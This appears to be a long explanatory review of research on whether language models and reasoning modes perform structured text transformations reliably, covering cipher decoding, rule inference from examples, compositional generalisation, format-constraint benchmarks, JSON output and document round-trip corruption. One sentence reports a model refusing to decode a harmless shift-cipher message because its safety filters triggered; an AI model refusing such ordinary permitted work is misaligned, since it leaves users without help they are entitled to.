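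*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models on nine ciphers, using 262 invented records with details such as names and passport numbers. The models saw three examples of each cipher and had to decode another text. The table shows exact-match scores for some of the ciphers. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Vigenère changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are the reasoning models.

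| Cipher | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 32.4% | 73.3% | 38.2% | 59.9% | 83.2% |
| Atbash | 14.9% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Reversed text | 28.5% | 10.7% | 25.2% | 14.9% | 63.9% |
| Vigenère | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Average of all nine | 9.9% | 25.9% | 8.8% | 40.6% | 45.1% |

R1 and o1 did far better than V3 and GPT-4o on the shift cipher and Atbash, but worse on reversed text. Li and colleagues found that many of the reasoning models' failures occurred on simple ciphers, and suggested that the models overanalysed these ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had the best average, so training for reasoning was not the only factor.

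Part of the difficulty was identifying the cipher. When the prompt named the algorithm, R1's score rose by 31.8 points and Claude's by 5.3. The low scores in the table therefore understate how well R1 could apply a rule it was given.

The predictability of the text influenced these models as well. They often replaced a word with a synonym, which suggests that they decoded part of a sentence and guessed the rest from its meaning. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and that of the reasoning model o1-mini fell from 24.3% to 5.8%. Lost predictability may not explain the whole drop, because noise can make a text harder to process in other ways. The synonyms are better evidence of guessing, because a one-letter error rarely produces a synonym.

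A similar preference appeared outside ciphers. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested whether models could follow the grammar of nested sentences that described implausible events. Reasoning models were more accurate than other models, but their traces still showed them favoring plausible meaning over sentence structure and sometimes rejecting correct but implausible answers.

Evidence on newer models is less complete. *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to decipher and translate texts in which a fixed substitution had disguised every letter. The prompt supplied word meanings and examples, but not the cipher or the original language. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, the model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. Its translations scored 36 on a measure of character overlap, compared with 61 for undisguised text. It seems to have relied on the word meanings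 and examples instead of undoing the cipher. This task is much harder than undoing a known shift, but guessing English every time is another example of choosing the most familiar possibility.

Chatbots can now easily decode a known shift in the most favourable case. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots a short message encrypted with a shift of 13 and found that even fast models without extended thinking could read it (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because the encrypted text triggered its safety filters. The test combined the most familiar shift with highly predictable words, since the message was a plain English question asking the model to reply with the name Christopher. A model that passes this test could still alter an invented surname when decoding text with a shift of 12.

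Random strings remove the help that readable text provides. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and treats all 26 shifts, including zero, as possible answers. No shift turns the strings into English, so any consistent preference for particular shifts must come from the model. Random strings are also useful when testing whether a model can decode a known shift. If the test includes random strings and rare shifts, the model has to work out each letter and then copy it into the answer unchanged.

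## Does reasoning help when the rule is unstated or new?

Most of the cipher prompts described the cipher, and shift ciphers appeared many times in the models' training data. Users often ask for less familiar transformations. They may give a few input-output pairs and ask the model to infer the rule, state a rule that appeared rarely or never in training, or ask the model to apply a rule to texts longer than their examples.

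### Inferring a rule from examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the prompt shows solved examples but never states the rule. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked for reasoning first. Direct answering scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average. They reported a relative advantage for direct answering of 41.88% on symbolic puzzles, most of which transform grids, but only 10.42% on text. The table shows average scores on the four text datasets and on one that transforms lists of numbers.

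| Dataset | What the model has to produce | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Action sequences from English commands | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | One invented language from another | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Formal notation from English sentences | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | An artificial language from English | 37.7% | 34.2% |
| List Function | A new list of numbers from a given one | 44.6% | 38.8% |

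The effect of reasoning varied a lot between models. On SCAN, it raised GPT-4o mini's score by 6.4 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 10.2. On COGS and List Function, the average gap widened as the number of demonstrations rose from 3 to 15.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model can discover a rule by reasoning in writing, which is harder than following a given procedure. Their demonstrations contained no reasoning. Least-to-most prompting had solved almost every command in one SCAN test, but its demonstrations showed how to break a command down.

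Worked steps in the demonstrations don't always solve the problem either. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), one symbol meant replacing words with their opposites and another meant swapping them, so a prompt with both symbols turned "Rich Humble" into "Poor Proud" and then "Proud Poor". Adding more demonstrations of single operations lowered accuracy on the combined task, even when the demonstrations of the combined task included the intermediate result. The models usually wrote both steps, but they sometimes imitated the wrong example in the first step and performed the wrong operation.

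### Does the extra text get in the way?

Zheng and colleagues suspected that reasoning puts too much text between the demonstrations and the answer. They tested this by having six models write irrelevant text before answering: one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or a countdown from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew longer. Filler tokens had helped some large models in the experiments described earlier, but those models already knew how to do the task and didn't have to infer a rule.

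The distance between the demonstrations and the answer can't be the whole explanation, because on COGS and one of the grid datasets, irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning even when it was longer. In another experiment, the researchers put each model's reasoning, without its concluding answer, before the demonstrations. The model then answered directly, with nothing between the last demonstration and its answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answering. Something in the reasoning itself was apparently harmful, most likely a wrong rule.

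### Right answers from wrong rules

Zheng and colleagues split the task in two to find out where the reasoning failed. In one prompt they asked the model only for the rule, and in another they gave it the correct rule to apply. The models were better at applying rules than at finding them.

In MiniSCAN, "synieusk" becomes "flauw", "syneaum" becomes "hyaently", and "thrioks" swaps the words on either side of it. "Synieusk thrioks syneaum" therefore becomes "hyaently flauw". Models both found and correctly applied the rules for 5.32% of the items, but an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt produced the right answer for 16.65%. The two figures come from different prompts, so a model may have found a rule in one run and missed it in another. Still, the threefold difference suggests that many of the right answers did not depend on a correctly stated rule.

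A reply from Llama 3.1 405B shows this more directly. The model had to infer from three examples that the output is everything after the first 0 in a list. Given [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], it correctly answered [53, 40, 93]. But the rule it had written selects numbers that follow a larger number, and its own code for that rule returns [89, 21, 53, 40]. The reply fails the test of step-answer consistency, like the replies in which GPT-4 misspelled a word in its steps but decoded it correctly.

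Zheng and colleagues conclude that the final answer combines the stated rule with a pattern that the model recognises without stating it. Among correct answers that followed a chain of thought, they compared cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded with cases where the stated rule was right but direct answering failed. The first kind was 7.5 times as common on List Function and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. If a model can already recognise the pattern, asking it to explain the pattern first can make its answer worse.

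Early reasoning models did not clearly outperform models that answered directly. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%) and slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly (28.4%). Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7% and 13.5%. On COGS, the only text dataset of the three, R1 scored 24.0% and V3 scored 30.8%. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly.

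### Newer models and altered arithmetic

More recent results are better, at least for simple rules. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) altered the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, such as making a plus sign mean multiplication. One alteration, which is close to a text transformation, reverses the digits of each number before the calculation and reverses the result afterwards, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. The models either inferred the altered rule from examples or read a description of it.

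| Model | 8 examples | 512 examples | Stated rule, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 47.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9% | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 73.7% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

About 20% of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a model that ignores the alteration can still score about 20%. GPT-5 did far better than that from examples alone, and with 512 examples it scored slightly higher than when it was given the rule. The experiment shows that a strong reasoning model can infer such rules, but because every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes.

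O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether an answer followed from the model's explanation. They gave another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, only the explanation and had it write a matching Python function. For GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B, the function reproduced the model's own answer in 92% to 99% of cases, a much closer match than one might expect from the MiniSCAN figures. But some explanations stated no clear rule, so Gemini had some freedom in translating them.

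The same method showed that a few examples often leave the rule ambiguous. With a single example, GPT-5's score rose by as much as 59 points when the researchers accepted any answer that followed from a stated rule fitting the example. With 16 or more examples, the difference almost disappeared. Zheng and colleagues used three examples for List Function in their main test, so some answers they marked wrong may have followed a different rule that also fitted the examples.

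For a transformation defined only by examples, it is therefore safer to ask the model for the rule as a program, run the program on every example, and have a person read the program before using it on new inputs. Running the program catches rules that contradict an example, such as a function that returns the wrong list. Only a person who knows the intended result can tell when a rule fits all the examples by accident.

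### Rules that contradict familiar ones

Stating the rule can remove most of the difficulty, but it doesn't always. When Qwen2.5 72B was given 512 examples, adding a description of the digit-reversal rule raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 85.3%. For a rule that converted the result to another number base, adding a description raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 43.6%. The model evidently had trouble carrying out the conversion even when it was given the rule.

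Rules are also harder when they give a familiar symbol a new meaning. In one test, Qwen2.5 72B had to infer from eight examples that arithmetic signs had exchanged meanings, and it scored 28.8%. When letters replaced the signs, so that "5 A 4" stood for "5 + 4", it scored 96.4%. The letters' meanings were just as new to the model, but there were no old arithmetic meanings to suppress. This suggests that a prompt should give a modified operation a new name, such as calling a customised cipher "rule K" rather than "a Caesar cipher with changes".

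Describing the rule in the prompt can also lead a model to change text that should stay the same. Qwen2.5 72B did worse with a description on rotations that leave a number unchanged, such as rotating the digits of 52 by two places. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model treated a new rule as requiring a new answer. In record conversion, the equivalent mistake would be altering a date that is already in the right format.

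### New combinations of familiar rules

A model may know each rule in a transformation but never have seen them together. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied this with DataAlchemy, an artificial setting in which they could control everything a model learned. They trained small transformers from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet. The other, in the paper's worked examples, rotates the string by moving its first letter to the end. Applied to "APPLE", they give:

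| Order | After the first operation | Final string |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, then rotate | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Rotate, then shift | PPLEA | CCYRN |

The shift and the rotation give the same result in either order, because the shift changes each letter regardless of its position and the rotation only moves letters. A model can therefore apply the steps in the wrong order and still reach the right answer.

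The main model had four layers and about 68,000 parameters, and it trained on four-letter strings. Each training example contained the string, labels for two operations, the intermediate string and the answer. The model scored 100% by exact match on the combinations it had seen in training. It scored about 0% on the pair that applied two shifts in a row after training on the other three pairs of operations.

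In one failure, the model had learned only to shift and then rotate, and the test asked it to shift "HUSP" twice. It wrote the correct intermediate string, "UHFC", but then named rotation as the next operation and answered "HFCU". The right answer was "HUSP", because two shifts of 13 places cancel out. Zhao and colleagues report many such cases of correct reasoning with a wrong answer. In this example, though, the answer followed from the wrongly named operation, and a reader could find the error by comparing the written operations with the requested ones.

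The opposite happened when Zhao and colleagues trained a model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the other. The model kept to the trained order but still got the right answer. They call this reasoning unfaithful because it departs from the instructions. But the steps may still be faithful to the model's computation, since it may have worked in the order it wrote.

To remove these lucky answers, the researchers added an operation that reverses the string. Reversal and rotation give different results in different orders.

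| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Right intermediate string | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reversal in both orders, and reversal twice | Rotation twice | 6.66% | 10.25% |
| Rotation and reversal in both orders, and rotation twice | Reversal twice | 100% | 9.19% |
| Rotation and reversal in one order | The other order | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy recovered quickly after the model trained on a tiny number of examples of the new combination, amounting to ten-thousandths of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly extends what the model has seen. It could also mean that the model had learned useful parts of the task and needed little help to combine them. Quick recovery alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

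### Is the reasoning a "mirage"?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" outside them. They support this with a theorem that limits the average error on test data. In the form they prove,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·Δ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R_test is the expected loss, or average penalty for errors, on test data, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss on one item. Δ measures how much the training and test data differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

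The theorem can't show that a model must fail on new combinations. If the test contains only combinations absent from training, the two sets of data do not overlap and Δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, but no loss can exceed B, so the inequality would hold however well or badly the model did. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes three objections to the paper. He argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the model has no opportunity to compare approaches or change its mind, as reasoning models constantly do. He also thinks a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reveal anything about large ones. And he points out that the paper never compares models with people, who also rely on familiar patterns and do worse outside their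 field.

The first objection is weaker for structured transformations than for reasoning in general, because the user wants fixed operations carried out. Knowing that a person might have made the same mistake doesn't help the user of a faulty converter either. The objection about model size is more serious, but the current version of the paper partly answers it. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two general models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations. On new combinations of operations they had trained on, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

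Even so, those two models do not show how a general model handles a rule stated in English. Before fine-tuning, they gave random answers to DataAlchemy prompts, which identify each operation only by a code. They learned the codes' meanings from about three million examples, including repeats (24,000 training steps of 128 examples each), all in one rigid format. Training that narrow may well teach a fixed routine. A prompt that says "shift every letter by 13 places, then do it again" gives a model much more information about the operation than a code does.

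GPT-5 scored 83.7% on altered arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning fails under even moderate changes. However, most of those questions involved a single calculation and one altered rule, so they did not test long combinations. The weaker claim that models do better on familiar patterns has much more support. It fits both the higher scores on shifts of 13 and the results of the arithmetic test in which signs swapped meanings.

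Theory also gives a reason to expect written steps to help with new problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10, and addition. The model could solve 7 × 26, which is new to it, using steps it already knows: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182. This works only if the model chooses the right sequence of steps, which the DataAlchemy models failed to do.

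### Training models to combine rules

Whether models can learn to choose the sequence seems to depend on their training. *OMEGA* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they can. It used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model pairs of mathematical skills separately. The model often scored above 69% on each skill but struggled with problems that needed both.

Experiments with string transformations have had better results. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked chains of string functions and then used reinforcement learning, which substantially improved accuracy on combinations not seen in training. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used 512 held-out problems to test chains of four functions, such as rotations, letter shifts and case changes.

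| Functions in the chains | After training on worked combinations | After further reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | About 40% | About 50% | Below 3% |
| The 11 that preserve length | 48% | About 61% | Below 3% |

Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so a model learns little from it if it almost never produces one. The worked combinations gave the training a starting point. Even the best of these models failed on more than a third of the problems, which is too many for unattended use.

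*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence in arithmetic problems made of linked parts. After fine-tuning on two-part problems, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. When the fine-tuning data contained no combined problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Researchers disagree about whether combined examples are necessary, but there is good evidence that they help. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

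Even after successful training, a model can still fail on some new kinds of problem. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Reinforcement learning raised its success on several new combinations of features from near zero to between 60% and 70%, but its success on qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero. In string transformation, the equivalent would be the difference between rearranging known operations and inventing one that was not in the training data.

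These experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the mirage claim. Models can learn to apply unseen combinations of operations by writing out the steps, even with the kinds of operation DataAlchemy uses. But the ability is uneven, and a model's success on each rule alone does not reliably predict its accuracy on all the rules together. The test set for a four-rule conversion therefore has to include records that need all four.

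### Inputs longer than the examples

Models can also fail to apply a familiar rule when the input is longer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed large models how to join the last letters of two words, then tested them on names of three and four words. Accuracy was lower than on two words but improved with model size. They concluded that chain of thought helps models handle inputs longer than those in the demonstrations.

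Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, extended the task to much longer lists. They tested GPT-4-Turbo with up to three demonstrations and also changed the rule in two ways. One variant joined the last vowel of each word. The other started with the first letter of word one and moved one letter further along in each later word, so that "Craig Alice" becomes "Cl". Averaged over lists of all lengths, accuracy was:

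| Rule | No examples or steps | Hand-written worked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter of each word | 10.00% | 51.06% |
| Last vowel of each word | 5.75% | 27.00% |
| First letter, second letter and so on | 1.81% | 26.00% |

The steps helped with all three rules, but as the lists grew longer, accuracy fell back to the level of direct answering. Even on long lists, however, outputs written after a chain of thought were closer to the correct string, measured by edit distance, than direct answers were. They contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the demonstrations taught the model what an answer looks like rather than a procedure for producing one.

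They reach the same conclusion from bracketed arithmetic expressions. All five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, solved every one of the 118 possible single-digit operations with a single-digit result. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers rule out accumulating errors as the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because in a long expression the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else, and testing isolated operations doesn't measure either skill. The letter task gives a reason to suspect copying, since dropped and doubled letters were also the main errors in least-to-most prompting, where the model was clearly following the procedure.

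Accuracy fell far less on longer problems when the model had less to keep track of. In a task where it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps. The model only had to track which side was up or count the flips, whereas in the letter task the string it has to reproduce grows with every word.

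In DataAlchemy, a model trained only on four-letter strings failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters "IGLLQ", it answered with only four. Packing the training text into blocks exposed the model to more varied lengths and improved its results on other string lengths, so at least part of the failure came from the uniform training data. Fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B had similar trouble when the number of operations changed. Both scored 100% on the two-operation chains they had trained on, but 0% on single operations. On three-operation chains, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.26%.

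These experiments don't establish how long an input the best models of late 2026 can handle, because GPT-4-Turbo is a 2024 model and the newer length experiments used small or narrowly trained models. The improvement from two-part to five-part problems in *Select and Improve* shows that suitable training can extend the length somewhat. But in the reordering task described earlier, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell steeply as the lists grew, even with a chain of thought. A prompt that works on ten-line files may fail on thousand-line files, and a score averaged over all lengths can hide the length at which it starts to fail.

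## Does reasoning keep formats exact and documents intact?

A model can apply every rule correctly and still produce a wrong output by adding a sentence of explanation or changing a line that no rule mentions. Reasoning before answering tends to help when the model has to count or coordinate parts of its output, but tends to hurt when one stray character breaks the rule. In longer documents, the main risk is that the model loses or alters content, and the effect of reasoning on this risk varies by model.

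### The same model with thinking on and off

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a request for an itinerary without commas. A ban on commas is as strict as any rule about a record's punctuation, although writing an itinerary is not a structured transformation because many answers would be acceptable. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. A checker ignored the reasoning trace and passed a final answer only if it met every constraint in the prompt.

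| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Failed only with thinking off | Failed only with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Thinking lowered the overall scores by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10% to 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail. Of four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points with thinking on and the fourth stayed level, while 19% to 24% of the prompts switched.

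The two families' results were much more alike in which kinds of constraint gained and which lost. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Change with thinking, Qwen3 | Change with thinking, Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and structure (5 types) | Total words, uses of one letter, number of placeholders | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact local form (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, a fixed closing phrase, repeating the prompt | −8.5 points | −9.6 to −5.3 |
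| No stable effect (11 types) | JSON format, a title, forbidden words | +0.6 points | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 column is weak evidence by itself. A constraint went into the second group because the Qwen3 models did worse on it with thinking on, so the group's average had to fall. The Hunyuan column is better evidence because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to those models. The two columns average the results differently, so comparing the signs of their values is more reliable than comparing the sizes.

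The constraint most relevant to structured transformations requires the model to repeat the prompt, because this tests verbatim copying and constrained editing is mostly copying. The Qwen3 models were consistently worse at it with thinking on.

Part of the harm came from longer answers, which have more places for a stray comma. With thinking on, answers averaged 11 to 67 words longer, depending on the model, not counting the reasoning trace. Senthil Kumar therefore compared only pairs of answers of similar length. In these pairs, the loss on exact local form shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points, while counting and structure still gained 3.6 to 4.7 points. This comparison leaves out the pairs whose length changed most, so it can't establish how much of the harm length caused. The smaller loss would also understate the damage in a structured transformation, where an added sentence is itself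 an error.

Overlooking the rules doesn't seem to be why the models failed. Senthil Kumar had a second model score how closely passages in the trace matched the constraint. The score was almost unrelated to success, with correlations of about 0.02 for counting and structure and −0.05 for exact local form. An answer can contain a comma even when the trace discusses the ban on commas at length.

Senthil Kumar studied constraints that a model met with thinking on but not off, or the reverse. He copied internal states from the successful run into the failed one, a single component of one layer at a time, using only states from before the model began writing. At least one copy fixed the error in 52% of the failures on exact local form, compared with 31% of those on counting and structure. Some errors of form may begin before the reasoning trace does, while the gains in counting seem to depend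 more on the trace. The comparison is loose because the failures on form occurred with thinking on and the failures on counting with thinking off.

### Prompted steps and four remedies

Asking for steps in the prompt can hurt instruction following more than turning on a model's built-in thinking. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints often depend on one another, and scored each answer by the share of constraints it met. A chain-of-thought prompt lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. On IFEval, the prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 75.2% to 59.0%, while turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking lowered its score only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

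Li and colleagues then read all the IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see where the steps had changed the result. In many failures, the model planned the content carefully but neglected a simple limit, such as a maximum word count. In others, it added something meant to help, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. The steps helped with requirements that go against normal writing, such as using the letter q six times.

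Most of this agrees with the Qwen3 results, but the findings on wrapping the whole answer in double quotation marks conflict. Li and colleagues list this among the constraints where reasoning improves compliance, while Senthil Kumar found that thinking consistently made compliance worse. Findings about a single constraint may therefore not carry over from one model to another, or from prompted steps to thinking mode.

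Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. When a transformer writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to one. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the words that stated each constraint, then measured how much weight those words received while the tested model wrote its answer. The weight was lower after a chain of thought. Some of that decline may be automatic, because the chain adds many tokens and the same total weight is spread across them all. The measurement also doesn't show that restoring the attention would restore accuracy.

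They tried four remedies. The first put corrected examples of typical failures in the prompt, and the second had the model review and revise its own answer. In the third, the model decided whether a prompt needed reasoning, and in the fourth, a separately trained classifier decided. The table gives IFEval scores for five of the models.

| Model | No steps | Steps | Corrected examples | Self-review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
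|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |

Li and colleagues favour the classifier, which recovered much of the loss on both benchmarks. But on IFEval, only three of the 13 models with full results scored higher with the classifier than without steps. For simple constraints, then, not asking for steps works about as well and needs no classifier. Seven of the 13 scored higher on IFEval with self-review than without steps, but on ComplexBench most models scored even lower with self-review than with ordinary steps.

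A reminder can also go inside the reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's trace and the model continues from there. For the itinerary, the trace would open with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas". The method raised IFEval accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points on four open reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gained the most, but even there the method beat a reminder in the ordinary prompt by only 1.9 points. That is encouraging for users of closed models, who usually can't write into the trace but can repeat a constraint in the prompt.

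### Does JSON output get in the way of reasoning?

Software can guarantee some formats. In constrained decoding, it works out before each token which tokens would keep the output valid, and the model has to choose from that set. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A,

for every t in A, and zero for all other tokens. A finished output then has matching brackets and the right field names. Its values can still be wrong.

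Researchers have disagreed about whether such restrictions make the values worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, objected that the study had used poorer prompts for the restricted outputs. When it reran some of the tasks with matching prompts, the restricted outputs scored slightly higher than the unrestricted ones.

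The order of the fields explains part of the disagreement. One of the tasks was joining the last letters of words. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the field for its reasons, like the first of these two records:

```
{"answer": "yn", "steps": "Amy ends in y, Brown ends in n"}
{"steps": "Amy ends in y, Brown ends in n", "answer": "yn"}
```

The two records are equivalent to a program that reads JSON, but the steps can affect the answer only in the second, where they come before it.

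A prompt writer can put the field for steps first, or let the model reason freely and fill in the format afterwards. Tam and colleagues removed most of the loss with the second option, having the model answer in prose and then convert its answer. Thinking mode has a similar effect when the format applies only to the final output, because the trace comes before it. The model can still make mistakes in the conversion, which is itself a structured transformation. If the prose ends with a clear marker, an ordinary program can copy the answer into the right field instead.

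Reasoning may matter less for whether the JSON is valid. Li and colleagues saw cases in which reasoning steps helped a model write valid JSON, while Senthil Kumar found no consistent effect. Constrained decoding largely prevents invalid JSON, so the model can use its reasoning to work out the values.

### Round trips through whole documents

When a model edits a document, it usually has to reproduce thousands of tokens that the instruction doesn't mention. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how well models do this. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. It uses the round-trip comparison described earlier, with the model carrying out both directions.

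One of the documents is an accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it receives those files and has to merge them in date order. A shortened, invented ledger shows how the comparison finds an error.

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 March, printing, 41.50; 5 March, train, 18.00; 9 March, paper, 12.20 |
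| After the split | Supplies: 2 March, printing, 41.50; 9 March, paper, 12.20. Travel: 5 March, train, 18.00 |
| After the merge | 2 March, printing, 41.50; 5 March, train, 81.00; 9 March, paper, 12.20 |

The merged ledger should match the original, and the train fare doesn't.

Round trips can follow one another, because each one should end where it began. If s is the original document and ŝⱼ is the version after j round trips, the score after k interactions is

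RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ⸝₂), where ŝₖ⸝₂ is the version after k/2 round trips.

The function sim splits both documents into their parts, such as ingredients and quantities in a recipe, and returns a similarity between 0 and 1. It ignores differences that don't affect the meaning, so 200 g of butter counts as equal to 0.2 kg. This makes it more lenient than exact match, so a file converter could fail more often than these scores suggest.

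A model could pass any round trip by copying the document unchanged, so Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 12,409 individual steps for this shortcut. The model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

A wrong edit can also go undetected in the comparison. If the model puts the train fare in the supplies file but leaves the entry intact, merging the files by date restores the original ledger. A high score is therefore better evidence that the content was preserved than that the split was correct.

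### Rare failures do most of the damage

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows how much of the original content six of these models preserved on average.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
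| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| o3 | 85.2% | 58.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost about 25% of document content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Individual documents mostly declined in jumps, although these averages suggest a slow decline. About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro had made at least one such error in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. Many documents therefore came through nearly intact while others lost a large part of their content. A clean result on one or two trial edits is weak evidence that a model is safe to use on the rest.

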